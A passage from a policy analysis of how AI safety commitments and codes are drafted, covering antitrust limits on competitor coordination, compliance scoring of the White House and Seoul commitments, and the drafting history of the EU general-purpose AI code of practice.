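The approach lets a developer challenge the scope of a standard before a committee has spent months on it. It also gives NIST early influence over how the standard is framed, since committees tend to edit the text in front of them. NIST can't make a standards body adopt a zero draft, and a private sponsor doesn't have to copy the method.

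### Why competition law favours open drafting

Competition law makes closed drafting riskier, because competitors who write rules together can write them to exclude someone, but the law doesn't require sponsors to publish anything.

The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines describe which standardisation agreements normally escape the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition. To qualify, a group must let every competitor in the affected market take part in setting the standard, and its procedure must let outsiders follow planned, current and finished work in good time. The agreement can't oblige anyone to comply with the standard, and everyone must be able to use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A group that misses one of these conditions has to assess its agreement's effects on competition, but it hasn't necessarily broken the law.

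Under the Guidelines, a group may limit participation for a time to move quickly, for instance at the beginning, as long as all competitors can join in at the major milestones. Informing and consulting outsiders can also reduce the harm of leaving them out. Two developers could therefore write the first version of an audit standard alone and bring in a third before settling it. This approach suits a pledge to delay new models less well, because its signatories do have to comply.

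Opening drafts to outsiders wouldn't make every agreement lawful. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to do better than the law required with emissions technology they had developed together. By the same reasoning, AI developers can more safely agree on a minimum amount of testing than on a maximum.

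Companies with a stake in a standard can pack an open meeting with their supporters. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, whose model electrical code many state and local governments adopted as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires, and wanted the code to permit it. Makers of steel conduit, including Allied Tube, recruited 230 people and paid for them to join the association and attend its annual meeting. The members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390.

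The association's board found that the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them. The Supreme Court still refused to give Allied Tube the antitrust immunity that companies have when they lobby a government. It accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they are based on experts' objective judgement and the procedure keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. So sponsors of an AI standard who show the draft to everyone still need a voting rule that no single group can exploit.

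The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives the bodies that run such procedures some protection under antitrust law. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work against its harms instead of condemning it automatically. If a body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in time, plaintiffs can also claim only their actual losses from it, rather than the usual three times that amount. To qualify for these protections, a body needs openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus.

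The Act expressly excludes participating companies from its protection. A frontier developer that helps write a standard inside a qualifying body can't rely on the Act if a court finds that the participants used the work as cover for an unlawful deal. Other statutes offer only limited help. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the protection in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which the 2004 Act amended, as partial.

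### A safety text and a release plan

The legal risk also depends on what competitors send one another. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that companies could share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack, without much antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that similar reasoning could cover model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. It lists technical standards among the riskier subjects, along with release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation.

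Suppose developer A sends B and C a draft clause that would require each signatory to have an outside auditor test any model that can find unknown software flaws unaided. The clause describes a precaution and discloses none of A's plans. But suppose A adds in the covering email that its next model will have this ability in March, and that it would delay the release until June if B did the same. A would then be disclosing commercially sensitive information and proposing a joint limit on output. A could share the clause widely, but it shouldn't send that email to any other company.

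Lawyers disagree about whether a safety purpose could justify a joint limit of that kind. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. An unnamed expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably stops agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all.

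David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes the opposite view. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are protected by the law on ancillary restraints, which permits restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, told reporters that the AI companies had created a problem by their choice of words, and that they could have stressed shared safety protocols and described slower releases as only a consequence. If he is right, sponsors should settle how a draft describes any delay in releases before they show the draft to rivals, because the wording may later become evidence.

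### Did frontier developers need a waiver in 2026?

Companies had little official guidance when they began to coordinate. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral), a commentator's newsletter. In March, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised clearer guidance (Eichelberger, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*, 2026). A month later he said his team discussed information-sharing in AI every day (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

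On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. He wrote that the US government would have to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

OpenAI disagreed about the waiver. On 15 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety, according to a Bloomberg account carried in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Reuters could not independently verify that account (CNA, *OpenAI is working with Anthropic, Google on AI safety, Bloomberg News reports*). AFP separately supported the existence of the talks, reporting the same day that OpenAI said it was working with the other two companies on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic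 and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The waiver remark rests on Bloomberg's account and is a company's opinion of its own conduct.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, criticized the idea of an exemption that day. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, because the combination could protect them from challengers. He was giving a personal opinion, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He objected to special treatment but did not say that the companies' talks were illegal. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, similarly objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

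The Justice Department sounded more receptive. Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of its antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to deal with AI. He added that any frontier laboratory that wanted to discuss a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* relays Bloomberg's report of the event.

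Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. That request can be consistent with Lehane's remark, since he was talking about safety work and a joint slowdown carries far more legal risk.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff made a narrower proposal, to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from them. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. As Bloomberg described it, the Banks and Schiff proposal would protect exchanges of information about threats, which covers much less than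 protecting joint decisions on when to release a model.

Private plaintiffs can sue without waiting for the agencies. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Their case relies entirely on public statements and press reports (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They also argue that the companies' discussion of a waiver shows they knew their conduct was risky. These are allegations, but they illustrate that publishing an unlawful agreement doesn't make it lawful and makes it easier for plaintiffs to find.

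Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed a formal exemption, and many favoured official guidance. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan the company has described. The Department publishes its reply and normally the request too, so sponsors who request a letter can expect outsiders to learn of the plan. The letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, although Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive.

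### What the rules leave to choice

Before the first full draft, sponsors can decide almost everything themselves. Even ISO and IEC don't restrict who helps write the outline of a proposed project. They also allow a national body to submit an existing standard directly to the enquiry vote, so a closed group can finish its text first and outsiders miss the committee stage.

Sponsors of voluntary commitments have even more discretion over who sees a draft. No disclosure rule required anyone to circulate the Seoul commitments or the White House Accord in draft. Even for the EU's code of practice, the AI Act provides only that the AI Office "may" invite developers of general-purpose models to help draft it.

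Sponsors of a pledge can still borrow parts of the formal procedures, such as announcing the project, publishing a draft for 60 days and answering comments, without giving outsiders a vote. Sixty days is a long time for developers that release new models every few months, and it may be too long if the danger is urgent. But if the sponsors control most of the market and expect customers or governments to demand that developers follow the pledge, a rival that never saw the draft can more easily argue that the sponsors meant to shut it out.

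## What happened when a few companies agreed first?

Companies signed the Biden administration's voluntary AI commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. In both cases, some developers joined a text that others had already signed, so we can compare the first signers with those that joined later.

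### Who wrote the White House text?

Little is public about how the commitments were drafted. When the White House announced the September round, it said that the president and vice president had met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and that it had then held another meeting, at the companies' request, on cybersecurity threats and best practices. Two of the eight commitments concern security, which may reflect that second meeting, but the announcement doesn't identify who drafted them. It is also unclear when Amazon, Meta and Inflection joined the talks.

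While developing the commitments, the administration consulted twenty governments, including those of Britain, Japan, Kenya and Chile, but not China's. Officials might have sent them a draft or only described the plan, so the consultation doesn't prove that any of them read the wording before publication.

The companies that signed in September could read the July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, before signing because the White House had published it. They signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Both texts contain the same eight headline promises, but they differ in scope and detailed terms, including those for *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour.

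| Subject | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those more powerful than any model already released, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2 | Those more powerful than the signatory's own best model |
| Companies' roles | No distinction | Responsibilities depend on a company's role in developing AI |
| Red-teaming | Significant attention to five kinds of risk | The same five, where relevant to the model's capabilities and use |
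| Legal limits on red-teaming and information sharing | None stated | Both must be consistent with privacy law, regulations and contracts |

The new scope was stricter for companies behind the frontier. If a developer released a model that beat its own previous best but not GPT-4, the promises about particular models would have applied to it under the September wording but not under the July wording. The other changes loosened the text in ways that suited companies that sell software to businesses and hold customers' data under contract, as Adobe, IBM and Salesforce do.

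The September signatories may have asked for the changes, but officials could also have made them unprompted after realising that the July wording didn't suit the next group. No request is documented, and nothing suggests that Apple changed the text.

### How the sixteen companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories on thirty yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a passage in the eight commitments. One indicator is whether a company covers its AI systems in its *bug bounty*, a programme that pays people for reporting security flaws. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest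 by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

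Companies scored lowest on protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to copy it. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they are inconsistent about whether Palantir earned the three available points.

The table below groups their company scores by when each company became involved. The averages for the first two groups are calculated from those scores.

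| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| At the May 2023 meeting, signed in July | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | 78% |
| Other July signatories | Amazon, Inflection, Meta | 57% |
| September signatories | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 45% |
| July 2024 signatory | Apple | 13% |

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Apple also had about five months between signing and the cut-off date, while every other company had more than fifteen.

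An earlier check of the seven companies that signed first, in July, had similar results. Wang and colleagues report that Melissa Heikkilä, writing for MIT Technology Review, asked the companies what they had done in the first year. All but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming and on marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

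### Does helping to write a text make a company keep it?

The group averages are consistent with the idea that companies carry out promises they helped to write. But the four companies at the May meeting also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in the month they signed. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the six members have the six highest scores, averaging 74%. None of the September signatories belonged to the Forum, so we can't use the scores to separate the effect of signing early from the effect of whatever else its members had in common.

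Inflection is the only company that signed in July and stayed outside the Forum. It scored 37%, below the September average, so signing early was not enough for a high score. But one example isn't enough to settle the question, and Inflection may have had little influence over the text.

Size doesn't explain the results well either. Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce are all large and scored between 13% and 53%, while Anthropic, which is much younger and smaller, scored 80%.

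Wang and colleagues didn't record what each company had in place before it signed, so it is harder to check whether the high scorers already had safety teams. They did award a point for evidence that a company gave its trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it, so it was a poor predictor of a company's total score.

The July and September groups differ most in how they treat outsiders who find flaws. Every July signatory earned at least one of the two points available for this, while seven of the eight September signatories earned neither. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce could all have afforded a bug bounty for AI. Salesforce had a bug bounty but received no credit because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The missing points seem to reflect less what each company could afford than how central AI models were to its business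 and how well it documented its work.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' existing practices matched the commitments better. That is the most plausible explanation, but authorship could be one reason for the match, since companies that help write a pledge are likely to include what they already do or plan to do. For example, the July signatories agreed to establish or join a forum for developing safety standards, and the four companies from the May meeting founded one in July. A latecomer would have had to find a suitable forum or gain admission to theirs.

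Some points may also reflect work that companies did before they made any promise. In addition to their own reading, the researchers used an automated search for what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", which was six months before the first signing.

### From the White House to Seoul

The Seoul text reused much of this material, and near the beginning it lists eight current best practices that follow the eight White House commitments almost item by item. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the text's main addition, the safety framework with risk thresholds, drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. These three companies therefore influenced the text by example, whether or not they helped to draft it. The UK and Republic of Korea governments published it without naming its drafters.

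Nine of the sixteen founding signatories had already signed the White House commitments, so much of the text was familiar to them. The other seven (G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai) were accepting a list that American companies had agreed with the American government ten months earlier. The group had also grown since the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where eight of the sixteen agreed to deepen access to their models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

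Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company in the first group. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they realised how much those companies' support would matter, but doesn't name the companies or describe what they were shown. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek did not sign, but it isn't known whether anyone invited them.

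The American case has the same gap, because the White House announced who had signed but not who had declined. Neither case therefore provides the name of a developer that was invited, read the text and turned it down.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including the four above, signed a domestic text called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. A state-backed industry alliance led the effort. Singer argues that the Seoul text directly inspired it, because the wording is similar and sometimes identical. Companies that sign the Chinese version agree to test their models and be open about the models' limits. It adds provisions on data security and open-source models but, unlike the Seoul text, doesn't centre on thresholds for severe risk.

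Singer gives two reasons for the difference, and either could have kept these companies out of the Seoul agreement even if they had seen the first draft. China wanted AI to boost its economy, and thresholds may have looked too restrictive. China also often launches a domestic version of an idea before joining an international one. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), a July 2025 update to the Chinese text called for stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI in frontier fields, and five more companies signed it.

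The Seoul list grew only once, on 7 February 2025, when Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) pointed out that they joined three days before the start of the Paris summit, when safety frameworks were due to be published. The governments' update log for the commitments records the new names but no change to the wording, so this was a case of open accession.

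### Which companies published a framework?

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks whether the signatories published the frameworks they promised. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had done so, according to METR's latest count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Signed | Had published a framework | Had not |
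|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
| February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

That is 63% of the founders and 50% of the latecomers. With only four latecomers, one more framework would have put their group ahead, so the difference is almost no evidence about the effect of joining late. Two companies in the right-hand column had published related material. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and that Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI.

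Whether a signatory had published a framework was more closely linked to its nationality than to when it signed. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published one, compared with three of the nine from other countries. None of the three Chinese signatories had. The commitments may have suited American developers better because they drew on those developers' own documents. American companies may also have faced more scrutiny at home, or expected American states to pass laws requiring frameworks.

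Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul commitments, so the commitments can't have caused those three to start. Nine of the seventeen other signatories later published one. The commitments therefore added at most nine companies with a framework, and fewer if some of the nine would have written one anyway.

The companies also vary in how much they promise in their frameworks. METR found thresholds based on a model's capabilities in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six were founding signatories, and three were the companies whose frameworks had inspired the agreement's text. The other companies haven't necessarily broken the agreement, because it lets them define thresholds in other ways,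 such as by estimating risk.

Even a framework with all these parts can leave a company wide discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low. The researchers say this may be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

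### Was it worth starting with a few companies?

The clearest advantage of having a few companies agree first is speed. The White House went from meeting four chief executives to having a text with seven signatures in less than three months. The September amendments suggest that a larger group would have had more to argue about, since the newcomers had different products and obligations to their customers.

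The first signatures may also have encouraged others. The number of White House signatories more than doubled within two months, as one would expect if companies had been waiting to see whether their rivals would sign. But the administration was also preparing an executive order on AI and pursuing legislation, so a company might have signed to stay on good terms with the government, whatever its rivals had done.

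Starting with a few companies can put pressure on the rest even if they never sign. Once several developers had published frameworks, legislators had examples to work from. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it, and New York passed a similar law in December. Legislators might have written such laws without the Seoul commitments. But if the frameworks did influence the laws, a small group of companies helped set terms for developers it had never consulted. Sponsors would count that as a success, but a developer outside the group could reasonably object.

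The main argument against starting with a few companies is that the text ends up suited to the people who wrote it. The White House asked every signatory to protect its model weights, including companies that mostly didn't develop models. It also asked them to mark AI-generated images and audio, and some companies earned full points for this only because none of their models produced either. The September preamble acknowledged that companies have different roles but didn't specify the duties for each role.

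Showing the draft early to companies such as Adobe and Salesforce might have exposed this problem while there was still time to write separate duties. Separate duties are feasible. The commitments against image-based sexual abuse that the White House secured in 2024 gave Meta and Microsoft different duties, reflecting the different platforms they run.

Weak implementation is a less convincing argument against starting with a few companies. The White House created no way to check whether companies kept their promises, and the founders also fell short, since no company met all thirty indicators. A text drafted by the whole industry could have had the same defect. Early readers could have asked for a reporting requirement, although companies reading a draft may be more inclined to ask for fewer duties than for more scrutiny.

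### What a comparison group would add

Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and only after they had signed, so their results can't be used to tell how much signing changed anyone's behaviour. The published averages were 69% for the July group and 45% for the September group. To use invented numbers, if the groups would have scored 65% and 35% without the commitments, signing added about 4 points for the July group and 10 for the September group, so the later signers changed more despite their lower scores. But if they would have scored 45% and 42%, signing added about 24 points for the July group and 3 for the September group.

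Researchers could narrow the possibilities by applying the same thirty indicators to documents from before July 2023 and to developers that never signed, such as Mistral AI. If signatories improved more than non-signatories over the same period, that would be some evidence that signing mattered. It wouldn't be conclusive, because companies already planning to improve may be the most willing to sign.

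Even that comparison would measure the effect of signing, not of seeing a draft. To measure the effect of seeing a draft, researchers would need similar developers that first saw the text at different stages, and a record of the changes each one requested. The White House could have created such a record in 2023 by keeping and publishing the comments it received on the July text before it issued the September one.

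## Did publishing the drafts of the EU code win signatures or provoke opposition?

Far more is public about how the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was written than about how the White House commitments were. Its drafters published three drafts before the final version, so anyone can compare the wording at each stage with the objections raised at the time. But every company that read those drafts also knew that the AI Act would bind it whether or not it signed, so it is hard to separate the effect of the drafts from the effect of the law.

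### The law behind the code

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every company that supplies a *general-purpose model*, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 also requires the few companies whose models pose *systemic risk* to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models from attack. Broadly, a model poses systemic risk if it is among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm.

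The code offers specific steps for meeting these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all suppliers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for suppliers of the most advanced ones.

Signing the code doesn't make a company immune from enforcement. In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), the experts who led the drafting, wrote that following the code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance. They also described it as a bridge until Europe's standards bodies produce formal standards for general-purpose AI models.

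### Three drafts and a four-month gap

The Commission's AI Office began work on the code on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. NEMO gives a figure of more than 1,400 stakeholders, which may include people who contributed in other ways. Four working groups then began drafting under independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

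| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Workshop for model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 10 and 11 December 2024 | Scheduled briefings for EU governments and the European Parliament |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Planned date for the final text |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |

Anyone could read the first draft, but the chairs invited written comments only from participants and observers in the process, and gave them two weeks. The World Trade Organization's code for standards bodies calls for 60 days, but participants in the EU process could comment again on the second and third drafts.

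The chairs included little detail in the first draft and asked readers questions, such as which other risks belonged on the main list. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the second draft contained new obligations as well as more detail and examples. So early readers commented on a text that could still become more demanding.

Companies also couldn't easily tell whether their objections had succeeded. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that the chairs might later drop suggestions they had adopted, and that some passages might be unchanged only because the chairs hadn't got to them yet. A company that cared about a clause therefore had reason to repeat its objection in every round.

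The third draft came out about three weeks late, and the European Commission announced it as the start of the last round. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they would take comments through a survey, working group meetings and workshops for providers. The public saw no further draft in the four months before the final text, and it is unclear who outside the drafting team read the revised wording in that time. The process was therefore much less open when the drafters were settling the final terms than when the text was changing most.

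### Did model providers have better access?

The companies the code was mainly meant for had their own workshop three weeks before the first draft appeared, so they could tell the drafters what they wanted before other participants had a text to criticise. More workshops followed, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) credits both these workshops and the working groups with shaping the drafts.

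Civil-society groups complained that the workshops gave model providers privileged access. The Commission had announced the workshops openly, and it described the overall process as one in which independent experts wrote the code with many stakeholders taking part. The providers may still have had more influence than anyone else, even though they did not draft the text.

Meeting developers separately had practical advantages. A developer knows better than a charity whether its staff can run a particular safety test before a release, and it may not want to discuss the details in front of its competitors. But a developer also saves money if the drafters believe the test is impossible, and when only developers are in the room, nobody with an opposing interest can challenge what they say.

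### Three provisions that people fought over

The list of systemic risks caused the sharpest dispute. The first draft required signatories to treat six things as systemic risks: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; the use of AI to automate AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Signatories could add others, such as large-scale privacy violations.

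By the third draft, discrimination had joined privacy on the optional list. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the AI Act's recitals name both as examples of systemic risks. It attributed the change to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk must come from capabilities that only the most advanced models have. On that reading, the risk of a model helping employers discriminate might not count if older models could do the same.

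Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act agreed with the critics. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, that they had never intended the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, argued instead in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the drafters had made two of the most problematic risk categories mandatory while weakening transparency, which would hurt smaller companies.

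The critics may have won back some of what they had lost. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission listed five risks that providers of the most advanced models must address: weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. But the Commission was describing what the law requires, so its statement is weak evidence that the drafters had restored the mandatory duty in the code.

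Industry pushed back on *external evaluation*, in which outsiders assess a model's risks. The first draft included a measure for independent experts, such as the AI Office or private evaluators, to assess both the risks and the company's precautions (A&O Shearman, 2024). After two rounds of comments, the third draft still included external risk assessments, which some technology industry bodies called "burdensome" (Slaughter and May). After the code was finished, the Commission included external evaluation in its first formal questions to developers in August 2026.

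The copyright provisions became stricter in at least one respect. The chairs had at first only encouraged companies to name a contact person for copyright holders and set up a way to complain. After the second draft, publishers and other rights holders pressed the drafters in their *Joint letters* to bring the next version into line with EU copyright law. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) lists both the contact point and a complaints service among the main measures in the final code.

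The timing is consistent with rights holders having won that change, but doesn't prove that they did. If they did, the change may have lost the code a signature, since xAI later gave the copyright provisions as a reason for not accepting the whole code. Consultation can't always increase support, because a change that satisfies one group of outsiders may be unacceptable to another.

### Opposition from Washington and Meta

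In April 2025, while the drafters were revising the third draft, the US government reportedly sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code. Companies also called for a delay. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration continued to object after the text was finished, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

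Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the final text came out, that it would not sign. It claimed that the code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Better drafting might have met the first complaint, but the second was about European policy as a whole, which the drafters had no power to change.

Some companies made similar complaints and signed anyway. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google warned about unintended consequences of the AI Act when it announced that it would sign. xAI said that parts of the Act and the code promoted safety, but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules were "clearly over-reach". It signed only the safety and security chapter.

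xAI's decision suggests that dividing the code into chapters gained more than the consultation did, at least in this case. Months of comments had not made the copyright rules acceptable to xAI. Because it could reject them separately, the EU still got a frontier developer to accept the chapter on severe risks.

### Who is on the list

The Commission had asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before their duties under the Act began. According to Euronews, 26 companies were among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

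In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, plus xAI, which had signed only part of it. The list still included all seven companies named above, as well as Anthropic. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on it. Some smaller companies were no longer listed, such as Accexible, which had been on the list in April. A company may leave the list because it objects to the code, but it may also have closed or stopped supplying models, so the lower total doesn't by itself show that support had weakened.

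### The second code, which Meta signed

The EU has since published drafts of another code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. It covers the marking of AI-generated material and the labelling of *deepfakes*, which are realistic but false images, audio or video. The code supports Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, six independent experts led the work through three rounds of consultation. They published two drafts before the final text of 10 June 2026 (Slaughter and May, 2026).

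Outsiders took part on more equal terms this time, at least formally. The AI Office selected participants who had answered a public call, including AI companies, civil society organisations and academics, and invited other organisations as observers. The European Commission says all of them could attend the plenary sessions, working groups and technical workshops.

About 190 organisations had signed the second code by the end of July 2026, and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). These totals aren't directly comparable with the first code's 21, because the first code is for companies that supply general-purpose models, and there are few of them. The second has one section for companies that make generative AI systems or marking tools and another for organisations that use such systems, so its signatories include the airline Lufthansa, advertising agencies and the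 National Bank of Romania. Only 103 organisations signed the section for makers.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed both codes. Meta signed the second after refusing the first. Amazon and IBM signed all of the first code but are not on the second's list of signatories, and neither is xAI.

### Would Meta have signed a text it first saw when it was finished?

Nobody can rerun the process in secret, but Meta and xAI have faced several texts that sponsors drafted in different ways.

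| Text | Did the sponsors publish drafts? | Is there a law behind it? | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | No | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | No | Signed | Signed |
| EU general-purpose AI code, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Refused | Signed one chapter |
| EU code on AI-generated content, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Signed | Not listed |

Meta refused the 2025 code but did not refuse the 2026 code, although both were drafted openly and had legal backing. This suggests that neither feature was enough to turn Meta against a text. The 2025 code's content is a more likely explanation, because rules on copyright and systemic risk affect more of a developer's business than a duty to mark images. If so, Meta would have refused the 2025 code even if it had first read the text in July 2025. The comparison is only suggestive, since it covers four texts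 over three years, and Meta's relations with the EU and the US government could have changed in that time.

Timing mattered more in Washington's case. Publishing the third draft probably made American officials' opposition earlier and better informed, because it gave them specific wording to attack while the drafters could still change it. If the Commission had kept the text private until July, the officials could still have objected to the Act, which was already law, but they would have had about three weeks to campaign against the code before the Act's duties began.

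The reported letter didn't stop the code. The Commission and the EU's governments approved the code, and most of the largest American developers signed it. The final text was about ten weeks late, but the letter can't have caused the whole delay, because the drafters had already missed their deadline for the third draft before the letter. The letter might have weakened particular clauses, and comparing the third draft with the final text could identify candidates. Attributing those changes to the letter would also require evidence that American officials asked for them and that the drafters had no other reason to make them.

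The case that the drafts won signatures is also weak. An invented example helps separate their effect from the law's. Suppose it costs a company 10 to prove in its own way that it complies with the Act, and 6 to do so through the code. The code's extra demands cost the company another x. It signs if x is below 4, because the code is then cheaper. Now suppose the company comments on a draft and the drafters reduce x by 1.

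- A company with an original x of 2 would have signed anyway.
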